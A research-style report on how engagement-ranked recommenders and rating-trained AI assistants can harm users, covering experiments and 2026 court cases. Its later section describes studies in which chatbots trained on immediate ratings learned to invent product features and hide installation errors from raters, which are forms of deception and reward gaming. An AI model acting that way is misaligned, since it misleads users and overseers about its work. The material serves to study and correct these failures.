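A ranking can also make users worse off by changing what creators make. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models a platform where creators compete for recommendations. Each creator makes one item and decides how much quality and how much clickbait to put into it. Both increase engagement, but clickbait does so with less effort and makes the item less useful to the user, while quality makes it more useful. Users accept an item only if it is at least as good for them as leaving the platform, and the platform shows the acceptable item with the highest expected engagement.

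In a simple version,

benefit to the user = baseline + quality − clickbait / tolerance

engagement = quality + clickbait

Suppose the baseline and the tolerance are both 1 and adding clickbait takes no effort. A creator who puts in 0.5 units of quality can add 1.5 units of clickbait before the user's benefit reaches zero. The item's engagement is then 2. A rival with the same quality and less clickbait would rank lower, so every creator adds as much clickbait as this limit allows, and users gain nothing from any item. If the platform recommended items at random instead, creators would have no reason to put effort into quality or to add clickbait, and their plain items would give users a benefit of 1.

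Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement leaves users worse off than random recommendation if users are all alike and a plain item has some value to them. If a plain item is worth no more than leaving, users get zero benefit from both methods. With two types of user, either method can leave users better off, depending partly on how much the two types differ in their tolerance for clickbait. The model therefore shows how engagement ranking can cause harm, but it doesn't imply that such ranking is generally worse than random recommendation.

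An ordinary A/B test would miss this harm. If the platform gave random recommendations to half its users and kept the engagement ranking for the rest, both groups would choose from the same catalogue of clickbait. In the example, both would get zero benefit, and the team would conclude that the ranking made no difference to users.

In the same model, when users are alike, the average quality of what they consume falls if clickbait takes more effort to make, because creators still need clickbait to compete and have less effort left for quality. With many types of user, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, which would give a company that cared only about engagement a reason to measure quality.

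There is little evidence from real platforms. The model predicts that items with more clickbait will also have higher quality, and Immorlica and colleagues tested this on tweets rated by 1,730 people. In feeds ranked by engagement, the correlation between how angry the author seemed and the tweet's number of likes was 0.13. But the test uses likes as the measure of quality, and angry tweets may simply attract likes. It also doesn't measure whether users end up worse off. The model assumes that users can judge an item before they open it, but clickbait works largely because they can't. Without that assumption, users could end up worse off than if they had stayed off the platform.

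### A small loss of engagement for a large gain in utility

In the clickbait model, users lose because the items get worse. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* describes how users can also lose when the items stay the same, because the platform never finds out what they would value most.

The platform shows two items at a time, and the user takes the better one or neither. A popular item has an average value of 1 to every user. A niche item is worth (1 − p)/p to its fans, who are a small fraction p of users, and −1 to everyone else, so its average value across all users is zero. If one user in 1,000 is a fan, the item is worth 999 to that user. Each choice has a random element, so people sometimes take an item they usually wouldn't.

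When fans are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by always showing two popular items, since most people will take one of them. The alternative strategy starts with one popular and one niche item. It keeps showing that mix to people who choose the niche item, and switches to two popular items once someone's choices suggest they aren't a fan.

The results depend on how much the platform values future sessions. If it values only the current session, the mixed strategy lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29.3%. If it values each session 1% less than the one before, the mixed strategy lowers engagement by only 0.12% and raises utility by 53.4%. The engagement loss is small because the platform usually learns from one session that a user isn't a fan. Each fan gains roughly 1/p in utility per session, so the average gain stays large, at about 1, however rare fans are.

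With p at one in 1,000, almost all the benefit in that average goes to 0.1% of users, and everyone else is slightly worse off for a session or so. Engagement and utility also conflict only when the taste is rare. If each session counts 1% less than the last, the model's formulas show that the mixed strategy produces more engagement too when more than about 0.6% of users are fans. In simulations where the platform didn't know the distribution of tastes in advance, the same trade-off appeared when strong niche tastes were rare, but not in every case.

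The fans' loss counts as harm if the default is the mixed list, but not if the default is no recommendations. The model also relies on the assumption that people choose what is good for them. A platform that used the same strategy with crash-diet videos would find the users who can't resist them and show those users more of them.

### Finding the sign of the correlation

These models predict different directions for the effect because their assumptions differ, so a team has to measure it in its own system. The team needs a measure of harm that doesn't come from the behaviour used to calculate the score. Checking watch time against return visits isn't enough, because a habit people regret can raise both. Assessors could label a sample of videos for dangerous advice, or the team could ask users a month later whether they had lost sleep or money.

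If the harm measurements had no noise, the team would need about 85 candidates for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 780 for a correlation of 0.1. If half the variation in the harm measurements were noise, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.21, and the team would need about 170 candidates to detect it. The team could manage that many web pages or written answers, but testing that many versions of a feed would be difficult because each version needs its own experiment.

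A random sample of candidates can still give the wrong answer. In the example where 1% of feeds use a trick, 85 random candidates have a 43% chance of including no trick version, and a sample with one or two would usually still show a negative correlation. The team should therefore also measure harm among the highest-scoring candidates and compare the average with that of typical candidates. Comparing averages is important because the correlation between score and benefit among top candidates can approach zero while selection still helps users. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this happens with bell curves when the goal varies more than the gap.

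The correlation between score and harm can also differ in sign between groups of users. Suppose it is −0.2 for 90% of users and 0.6 for the rest. Launching the highest-scoring of 100 candidates lowers average harm by 0.3 standard deviations but raises it by 1.5 for the remaining 10%. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for checking proxies in online experiments, tests whether the proxy and the real outcome move in the same direction in each segment of users. A team could apply this test to harm if it recorded harm as an outcome and could identify the segments that matter.

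Creators may change the correlation after the launch, so the team would have to measure it again once creators have had time to respond. To see their response, the team could change the ranking for a whole country or language, instead of for a random half of users, and compare harm there with harm in similar places that kept the old ranking.

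## What studies of recommender systems find about harm to users

Suppose an app shows someone 50 crash-diet videos in a week, and by the end they are skipping meals. An auditor can't tell from the feed alone how much the recommender contributed. The user may have searched for the videos, followed the people who make them and skipped everything else, or they may have started the diet before opening the app. To show that the recommender caused harm, the auditor has to work out what the app would otherwise have shown and how the user would then have fared.

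People have misjudged the effects of recommendations by looking at exposure alone. Later studies found that viewers often reached extreme political channels on YouTube through outside links and their own subscriptions, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Many had believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers there step by step. Correlations between social media use and mood can also mislead, because unhappy people may use the apps more. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) applied the usual correlational methods to data from their own experiment and got results that differed from the experimental ones in no consistent direction.

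### Counterfactual audits

A recommendation depends on the user's own history, on the data from other users that trained the system, and on the algorithm. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, argue that an auditor who looks only at the recommendations can't separate these causes. Their example is an Instagram user who watches only dog videos, even when the app suggests other things. This user's feed would score poorly on a standard measure of diversity, although it is exactly what the user wants.

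Akpinar and colleagues propose asking how the recommendations would change if the user had behaved differently, or if the training data had been different. Their audit has three steps:

1. Choose a set of allowed changes, such as altering up to five of the user's past ratings.
2. Run the recommender with those changes and record what it recommends next.
3. Summarise the results as a number.

They define two such numbers. Reachability measures how much control users have over what they get:

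reachability of an item = the highest probability of the system recommending it, over all allowed changes to the user's own history

Stability measures how much other people can alter a user's recommendations. The auditor leaves the user's history alone, changes the data of a limited number of other users, and records the largest difference in what the system recommends. A large difference means a small group could manipulate what others see.

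Suppose two apps each fill nine-tenths of a user's feed with diet videos. In the first app, the user can raise the chance of getting a cooking video from 2% to 60% by changing five ratings. In the second, no five changes raise it above 3%. The two feeds look alike and might produce the same watch time, so the company's usual metrics wouldn't distinguish them. Reachability, which measures how far users can raise that chance by changing their ratings, does distinguish them, and it suggests that the second user would struggle to get away from diet videos.

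The original audit covers only the next recommendation. In *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024) extended it to several rounds, in which each user response affects what comes next. They compared a standard recommender, which ignores the order of a user's ratings, with a neural network that uses it. The standard one gave users more control over their own recommendations but was easier for other users to disturb.

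Neither number measures harm, since a user with complete control can use it to get more crash-diet videos. Reachability also assumes that users find the most effective changes to make, which few people would manage while scrolling. Akpinar and colleagues suggest averaging over random changes instead, which seems closer to how people behave. The audit also requires running the algorithm on altered data, which outsiders usually can't do with a commercial system, so they need some other comparison.

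### Twitter's engagement ranking

Twitter, now called X, let users choose between a feed ranked by predicted engagement and a feed of the newest tweets from accounts they followed. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets from each user's two feeds. A browser extension hid the ranked feed during collection. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

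Each person rated tweets from both feeds, so the comparison accounts for whom they had chosen to follow. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the newest-first feed, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

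Tweets in the ranked feed were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24 standard deviations) and left readers with a worse opinion of the other side (by 0.17). Readers might misjudge an author's tone, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets and got similar results.

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Study participants also liked its tweets slightly more overall, but they wanted its political tweets less than those in the newest-first feed. A company that looked only at total time would have no reason to suspect this.

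The study also gives some evidence on whether return visits reflect satisfaction. Milli and colleagues predicted that the ranked feed would make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that companies test rankings for their effect on retention, and that pleasant feelings should bring people back. This was the only one of their five main predictions that failed. Readers felt happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

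The researchers also built a third feed from the tweets each participant most wanted to see. It contained less anger and made readers happier. It was also less hostile, but almost entirely because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so a feed people prefer may still encourage them to think badly of their opponents.

It is unclear how much of this is harm to the user. Anger at a tweet about a real injustice may be appropriate, and a worse opinion of political opponents mainly affects other people. The clearest sign of harm to users is that they said they would rather not see the political tweets the ranking chose. That effect was modest, and it was measured at one point in time on a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. But if people have learned to write the kind of tweet that ranks well,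 the newest-first feed will also contain more of those tweets, and the comparison will understate the ranking's total effect.

Guess and colleagues (2023) ran a longer experiment on the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram. They found no significant effect on how people felt about the other party in general, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. Milli and colleagues note that the two results are compatible, because a reaction to a single tweet may fade quickly. Like an ordinary A/B test, the experiment by Guess and colleagues also couldn't detect harm from what the ranking encourages people to write.

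### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

Another way to study a recommender is to change its ranking and see how users respond. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses one such experiment on one of China's largest short-video apps, which has over 400 million daily users. In 2022 the company asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app raised these videos' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once they had received a reminder.

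The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the week of the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% in the group with the reminders, and total use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have watched. The reminders featured celebrities, and when people watched them, the system learned to recommend more celebrity videos. The changes in users' feeds after the campaign fit this explanation.

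The campaign failed in its stated aim of reducing unhealthy late-night use. But it did well on the company's main business measure, which is how much people use the app, so an engineer who didn't know its aim would probably have recommended keeping the campaign.

It is harder to say whether users were worse off, because the main outcomes are time on the app and the videos people saw, and neither directly measures sleep or mood. Luo and colleagues also describe the change as an improvement in matching people with videos they like, but someone can enjoy the extra videos and still be exhausted at work the next day. Use between 1 and 5 a.m. is a better sign of lost sleep than total watch time, and the company could have followed up with a short survey about how people had slept.

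The effect on a few people was probably much larger than the average. Only 18.5% of users in the reminder group received one of the videos (most of the others may have been asleep), compared with 2.3% in the other group. If the reminders affected only the people who received them, the increase in minutes for someone who saw one because of the campaign was about six times the group average.

### Paying people to leave

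To learn whether social media makes people feel worse in general, researchers have paid them to stop using it. Allcott and colleagues ran the largest such experiment, in the weeks before the 2020 US election. Independent academics worked on it with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta couldn't block publication.

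The participants used Facebook or Instagram for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers offered 27% of them, chosen at random, $150 to stay off the app for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the past four weeks. The researchers combined the three answers into an index of emotional state.

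| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Change in daily use of that app | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Change in daily use of all phone apps | −9 minutes | about zero |
| Change in emotional state (standard deviations) | +0.060 | +0.041 |

During the five weeks when only one group was staying away, 15–20% of the people with the longer offer used the app on a typical day, compared with about 90% of the comparison group. An engagement dashboard would have shown a large drop, but the people who left felt slightly better. They could have left for free at any time and hadn't, which is a reason to doubt that daily use shows what is good for people's mood. Leaving may still not have been better for them overall, since they may also have lost touch with friends or missed useful news.

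The improvement was small. Averaged across the two apps and three questions, it was equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average, and leaving Facebook had a little over a fifth of that effect. The Instagram result was not statistically significant once Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. Some of the improvement might have come from the larger payment.

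Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram, at 0.111 standard deviations. The estimates for younger men and for everyone aged 25 or over were less than half as large, and none was distinguishable from zero. This pattern fits public concern about young women on Instagram, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison, and the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. On Facebook, people over 35 gained more than younger users.

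People who had used the apps most did not gain significantly more from leaving than other users did. If that is right, a company can't find the users it harms just by looking for those with the longest sessions.

These results are weaker evidence about recommenders than they seem. Participants stopped using the whole app, including its posts from friends and its notifications, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effects of everything else in the app. Allcott and colleagues cite earlier evidence that Facebook worsened students' mental health when it first spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005. Facebook had no news feed then, so any harm it did must have had another cause.

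People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of theirs on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube. If those apps affect mood in the same way, the result understates how much better people would feel if they spent less time on their phones.

### Why the results differ

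Some studies measure immediate reactions, while others measure a lasting state of mind. Milli and colleagues asked participants about each tweet as they read it, and found that the ranked feed increased anger by 0.27 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues asked about the previous four weeks, which also included work, family and an election. A feed that annoys someone several times a day may hardly change their answer about the whole four weeks. Both measures are valid, but they shouldn't be averaged together.

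A study may also find no effect only because it was too small. The smallest estimate among the earlier experiments that Allcott and colleagues reviewed came from a study of 151 people, in which a week without Facebook made people feel better by 0.02 standard deviations, a result that was not statistically significant. With two equal groups and a simple comparison of averages, a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.46 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting the 0.06 that Allcott and colleagues found for Facebook, a study would need about 8,700 people.

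Mood in the comparison groups was 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations lower around the election than before it or a month later, so leaving social media might help people less in a quieter year. But politically active participants didn't gain significantly more than others, so there is no clear sign that the election explains the result.

The participants are unusual. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and the researchers excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave the apps. This removed people who get a great deal from the apps, and probably also people who can't stop using them. Correcting for age, race or politics wouldn't make up for the absence of either group, and nobody knows which absence affects the results more.

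As with watch time, a small average change in mood can hide serious harm, even in a representative sample. Suppose leaving Instagram improved the mood of one user in 20 by 0.82 standard deviations, about three times the effect of a typical psychological treatment, and did nothing for the rest. The average improvement would be 0.041 standard deviations, which is what the experiment found, and harm on that scale to one user in 20 would be an important public health problem. But the average would also be 0.041 if everyone felt very slightly better, which would hardly matter to anyone. Comparing groups such as young women narrows the possibilities, but the people at risk may have nothing in common that surveys measure.

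Experiments on individuals also leave everyone else's behaviour unchanged. Someone who quits Instagram alone may miss invitations that their friends still send there. If the whole group quit, they might make plans some other way and all be better off. Allcott and colleagues give this as one reason their results might not apply to many people leaving at once.

Together, the experiments provide evidence that Facebook slightly harms mood on average, and weaker evidence that Instagram does, with possibly larger effects on young women. They do little to rule out severe harm to a minority of users. They also provide little evidence of how much of the harm comes from recommendations, because the experiments that measured mood over weeks removed the whole app, and the Twitter audit measured only immediate reactions.

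### What Meta's own research found

In 2020, Meta ran an experiment called Project Mercury. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta's researchers worked with the survey company Nielsen to test what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Internal documents said that after a week away, people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, even though their absence would have lowered any count of active users.

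These documents became public through a lawsuit that American school districts brought against Meta and other companies. The districts allege that Meta buried the result and called off further work. Meta disputes this. Fast Company reports that Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", meaning that people may report feeling better because they expect to. According to the filing, some employees disagreed with the company's dismissal of the findings.

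Stone's objection is reasonable for a study that asks people how they feel after a week they know they spent off Facebook. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues partly answers it, because everyone left for at least a week and so both groups knew they were in a study about leaving social media. The longer absence still improved mood, though participants knew how long they had been away, so expectations could have played some part. The direction of the Mercury result is therefore credible, but the true average effect may well have been small. The published experiments can't settle whether Meta hid the result for commercial reasons.

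### What the courts have decided

American courts heard several cases about social media and young people's mental health in 2026, and the largest sums came from settlements. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by dozens of states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). In October, during another trial, it settled with a teenager who said that the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook had damaged her mental health (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Settlements end a dispute without a court deciding whether the claims were true, so neither agreement is evidence about whether the apps harmed anyone.

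A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The verdict concerns one person, so it can't show how common such harm is.

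The most detailed decision came from New Mexico, whose attorney general had sued Meta. New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) sets out the two stages of the case. From February to March, a jury heard claims under the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. In May, a judge heard the state's claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the public as a whole.

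The jury in New Mexico's case against Meta found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. Linda Singer, a lawyer for the state, argued that Meta's algorithms aim for "engagement and time spent for kids", CBS News reported. A verdict on unfair practices doesn't by itself establish that the ranking harmed anyone's mental health.

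In his August decision, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid wrote that "Meta’s platforms are a significant contributing cause to the crisis" in teenage mental health in New Mexico (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). He ordered Meta to establish a $567 million fund to pay for measures to address the harm. He also found that Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and content recommendations, according to *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (Volack and Zahn, 2026).

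The court made this finding after hearing evidence from both sides, so it carries more weight than an allegation in a lawsuit. Unlike an experimental result, though, a "significant contributing cause" has no effect size, and the finding covers the platforms as a whole. It therefore doesn't show how many teenagers would have been well if Meta had ranked their feeds differently but kept autoplay and notifications.

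Biedscheid also refused the state's request to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). He did order warnings on the platforms and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Meta has said it disagrees with the verdict.

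The limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, relies on the same number as an engagement test but treats long use as a danger rather than a success. A teenager who watches crash-diet videos for 40 minutes every night would use only 20 of the 90 hours.

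## How AI assistants are rated for helpfulness and what the ratings leave out

A teenager who wants a crash diet can ask an AI assistant for one instead of waiting for a feed to show it. The assistant writes a new answer to each request, so its developers, unlike those of a video feed, have no record of how earlier users reacted to the same item. They rely mostly on people or other language models to judge how good the answers are.

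### From two answers to a score

Developers usually train on these judgments in four steps:

1. The assistant writes two answers to the same request.
2. A rater reads both and picks the better one.
3. The developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a number that predicts which answers raters will pick.
4. They train the assistant to write answers that get high numbers.

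Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The third step relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(rater picks A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the reward for answer A. If three-quarters of raters pick A over B, A's reward must be higher than B's by ln 3, or about 1.10. If raters split evenly, the rewards are equal.

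Suppose two answers about bathroom mould are identical except that one includes a tip to add vinegar to bleach. If raters don't know that the mixture is dangerous and the tip doesn't affect their choice, half will pick each answer and both will get the same reward. If 60% prefer the answer with vinegar because it has an extra tip, its reward will be 0.41 higher, and training will push the assistant towards giving that tip.

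In the fourth step, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The penalty limits how much the assistant can change, but it depends on the size of a change, not its danger. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). The raters still judge the same answers without knowing what happened next.

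The formula also leaves out how serious a harm is. If 90% of raters prefer A to B, A's reward is 2.20 higher, whether they prefer it because it has neater headings or because B could kill someone. In theory raters agree more when more is at stake, but once nearly everyone agrees, a worse harm can hardly widen the gap in reward.

The reward scale also has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change any prediction about which answer raters will prefer, so a reward can't show that an answer is worse than no answer. Developers could fix this by including a refusal among the answers that raters compare. For search, nDCGf and compatibility can show that a list of results is worse than no results.

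### Who does the rating

Paid workers rate answers to other people's problems and never learn what those people did with the advice. Users who press thumbs-up know the problem better, but they usually rate the answer before acting on it.

On public comparison sites such as LMArena, visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to give each model a single rating that predicts how often it will win. On the scale these sites borrow from chess, a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes. Suppose a model with that lead starts giving a deadly answer to one request in 1,000, and every voter who gets one notices and votes against it. Its win rate falls from 64% to 63.94%, which lowers its rating by about half a point.

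Language models also do much of the rating, since they are faster and cheaper than people. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as standard practice and cites evidence that training on a model's feedback works about as well as training on human feedback. An LLM judge may know more chemistry than most users and could well catch the vinegar line, but it doesn't know what other medicines a user takes unless the conversation mentions them. Developers often check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, and a judge that always agreed with them would miss every harm they miss.

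### A rating is a forecast

All these raters usually judge an answer before its consequences have happened. The consequences therefore affect the score only through the rater's guess about them. Liang and colleagues call the result the foresight value of an interaction. In simplified form,

foresight value = Σ (probability the rater gives to a situation after reading the answer) × (how well off the user would be in it)

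An assistant can raise this number by giving advice that works out better, or by making the rater more optimistic.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture), and there is a 20% chance that the cheapest set has it. A suitable set is worth 1 to the shopper, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant gives the true odds, the shopper expects 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 from buying the set, so they buy nothing. If the assistant says that the set has 8K and the shopper is 90% convinced, they expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. They buy it and leave a good rating, but their average outcome is still −0.6.

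### Simulated customers and an invented feature

To test whether training on immediate ratings leads to this, Liang and colleagues simulated three kinds of advice: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. In each conversation, a chatbot advised a customer on three options. Every option had a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution or a restaurant's dessert menu, and the product data listed each feature as present, absent or unspecified. Only the chatbot could see this data, so the customer had to ask about it.

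The customer had one absolute requirement. The researchers defined true utility as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the customer buys something that doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid

If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores 0.77.

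The chatbots were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and the raters. For each kind of advice, the training data had 10,000 comparisons in which a simulated customer talked to two shops' chatbots and picked the more satisfactory service. The customer picked right after the conversations in one version of the data, and after learning how the purchases had turned out in the other. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, trained with either DPO or PPO, a common method that uses a reward model.

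| Training method | When the customer gave feedback | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed and would have been better off buying nothing.

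Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility for restaurants and courses. Liang and colleagues reported those results on a scale from 0 to 1, so only the shopping results show customers doing worse than if they had bought nothing.

In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C had it, at $1,860 and $1,438. The data didn't include the resolution of option B, which cost $1,010. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K too, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on simulated outcomes recommended C.

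The behaviour carried over slightly to tasks other than shopping. On HaluEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on question answering fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback. After training with simulated outcomes, it was 58%.

### The same test on people

Simulated customers may be easier to fool than real ones, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online for ten shopping scenarios. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on simulated outcomes. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price, then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

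| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbot that left people worse off got a slightly higher first rating. An A/B test would need about 6,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, and a team that ran it and trusted the ratings would launch the worse chatbot. First ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the other chatbot, so ratings are more informative when the assistant is already truthful.

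The researchers also compared their simulated rater, Llama-3.1-70B, with people. In each of ten scenarios, a majority of the 30 participants preferred the same shop as the model. This is only modest support for the simulation, because ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 74%. Agreement with people is also a weak check on LLM judges, since this one still gave near-perfect satisfaction scores to a chatbot that was misleading its customers.

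Nobody in the study spent their own money, and participants couldn't look up products elsewhere, as real shoppers could. The chatbots were far weaker than today's assistants, and most of the customers and raters were simulated. The study is good evidence that training on immediate ratings can teach a model to mislead people, but it doesn't estimate how often commercial assistants do so.

### Showing the outcome before asking for a rating

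Liang and colleagues call their fix reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After the customer decides, a language model simulates what happens next, for example that the television arrives and doesn't have 8K. The rater sees this outcome before giving feedback. The simulation doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating no longer improves the rating.

The simulator doesn't have to be very good, because the chatbot can't influence the simulator's mistakes. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes of its own advice, true utility under PPO was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator.

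Harms that take longer to appear need a longer simulation. If each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, stopping after N steps can distort the comparison between two assistants by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (best − worst outcome in one step) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and outcomes that differ by at most 1, the limit is 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. This assumes the simulated steps are right.

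That assumption is reasonable for televisions, since a table lists which ones have 8K, but no table lists whether quitting a job will make somebody happier. A simulated outcome for that kind of advice is another forecast. The assistant can't exaggerate it, but the forecast can still be wrong, and the same simulator would repeat its mistakes across many users.

### Harm that raters can see

Raters do mark down obviously bad advice, and few would approve of an answer that told them to drink bleach. In the human study, the average rating for the misleading chatbot fell by more than a point once buyers knew what they had bought. The conversations and the rating scale were the same, so the buyers cared about the outcome but had lacked the information to judge it.

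Preference scores can reflect harm that a rater recognises in the answer, but they miss harm that depends on facts outside it, such as a television's real resolution or a user's other medicines. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 answers are harmful and raters can recognise 80 of them. Training that removes those 80 makes users much safer. But more ratings of the same kind won't identify the other 20, so a developer who uses them to check for harm will find none.

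### Raters who see only part of what happened

An assistant can also get a better rating by making a failure harder to see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what a model learns from RLHF when raters see only part of what it did. In their main example, an assistant installs two pieces of software and the rater reads a log of the work. The assistant can switch off error messages when it installs the second piece. If the log doesn't mention that piece, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

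This example uses made-up numbers to illustrate the incentive. Suppose the second installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, a failure with an error message is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because it takes longer to find. On average, installing with errors visible is worth 0.5, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0.

Suppose a rater who finds no mention of the second installation in the log thinks there is a probability p that it failed and the errors were hidden, and a probability 1 − p that the assistant never tried it, which carries no penalty. To this rater, installing with errors hidden appears to be worth 3 − 3p on average. That is more than 0.5 unless p is above 0.83, so training rewards hiding errors when p is below that threshold.

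Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They measure how much raters overestimate an assistant's work on average, and how much they underestimate it. By definition,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose training produces an assistant with a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the one that is best for the user. Then either overestimation has gone up or underestimation has gone down. The researchers call an increase in overestimation deceptive inflation, a term that doesn't require any intention to deceive. In the installation example with p at 0.2, hiding errors has a true value of 0 and an apparent value of 2.4, and the whole gap is overestimation.

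The researchers call the second result overjustification. The assistant spends the user's time or money proving that it did well, for example by printing a long log the user would rather not read. They compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The result also covers direct preference optimization (DPO).

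The missing facts in this example are about work the assistant has already done, while Liang and colleagues studied consequences that come after the rating. A user who relies on a false report that a job is finished faces both problems.

One fix is to give the training program information about what the rater could and couldn't see. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed, this produced the best behaviour in three, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. The method can fail when two outcomes look identical to the rater, because no amount of feedback will show which one the user would prefer. A company could also pay some raters to examine the full record, or let raters question the assistant about what it did. Questioning depends on the assistant replying truthfully, and how to ensure that is still an open research problem.

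### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

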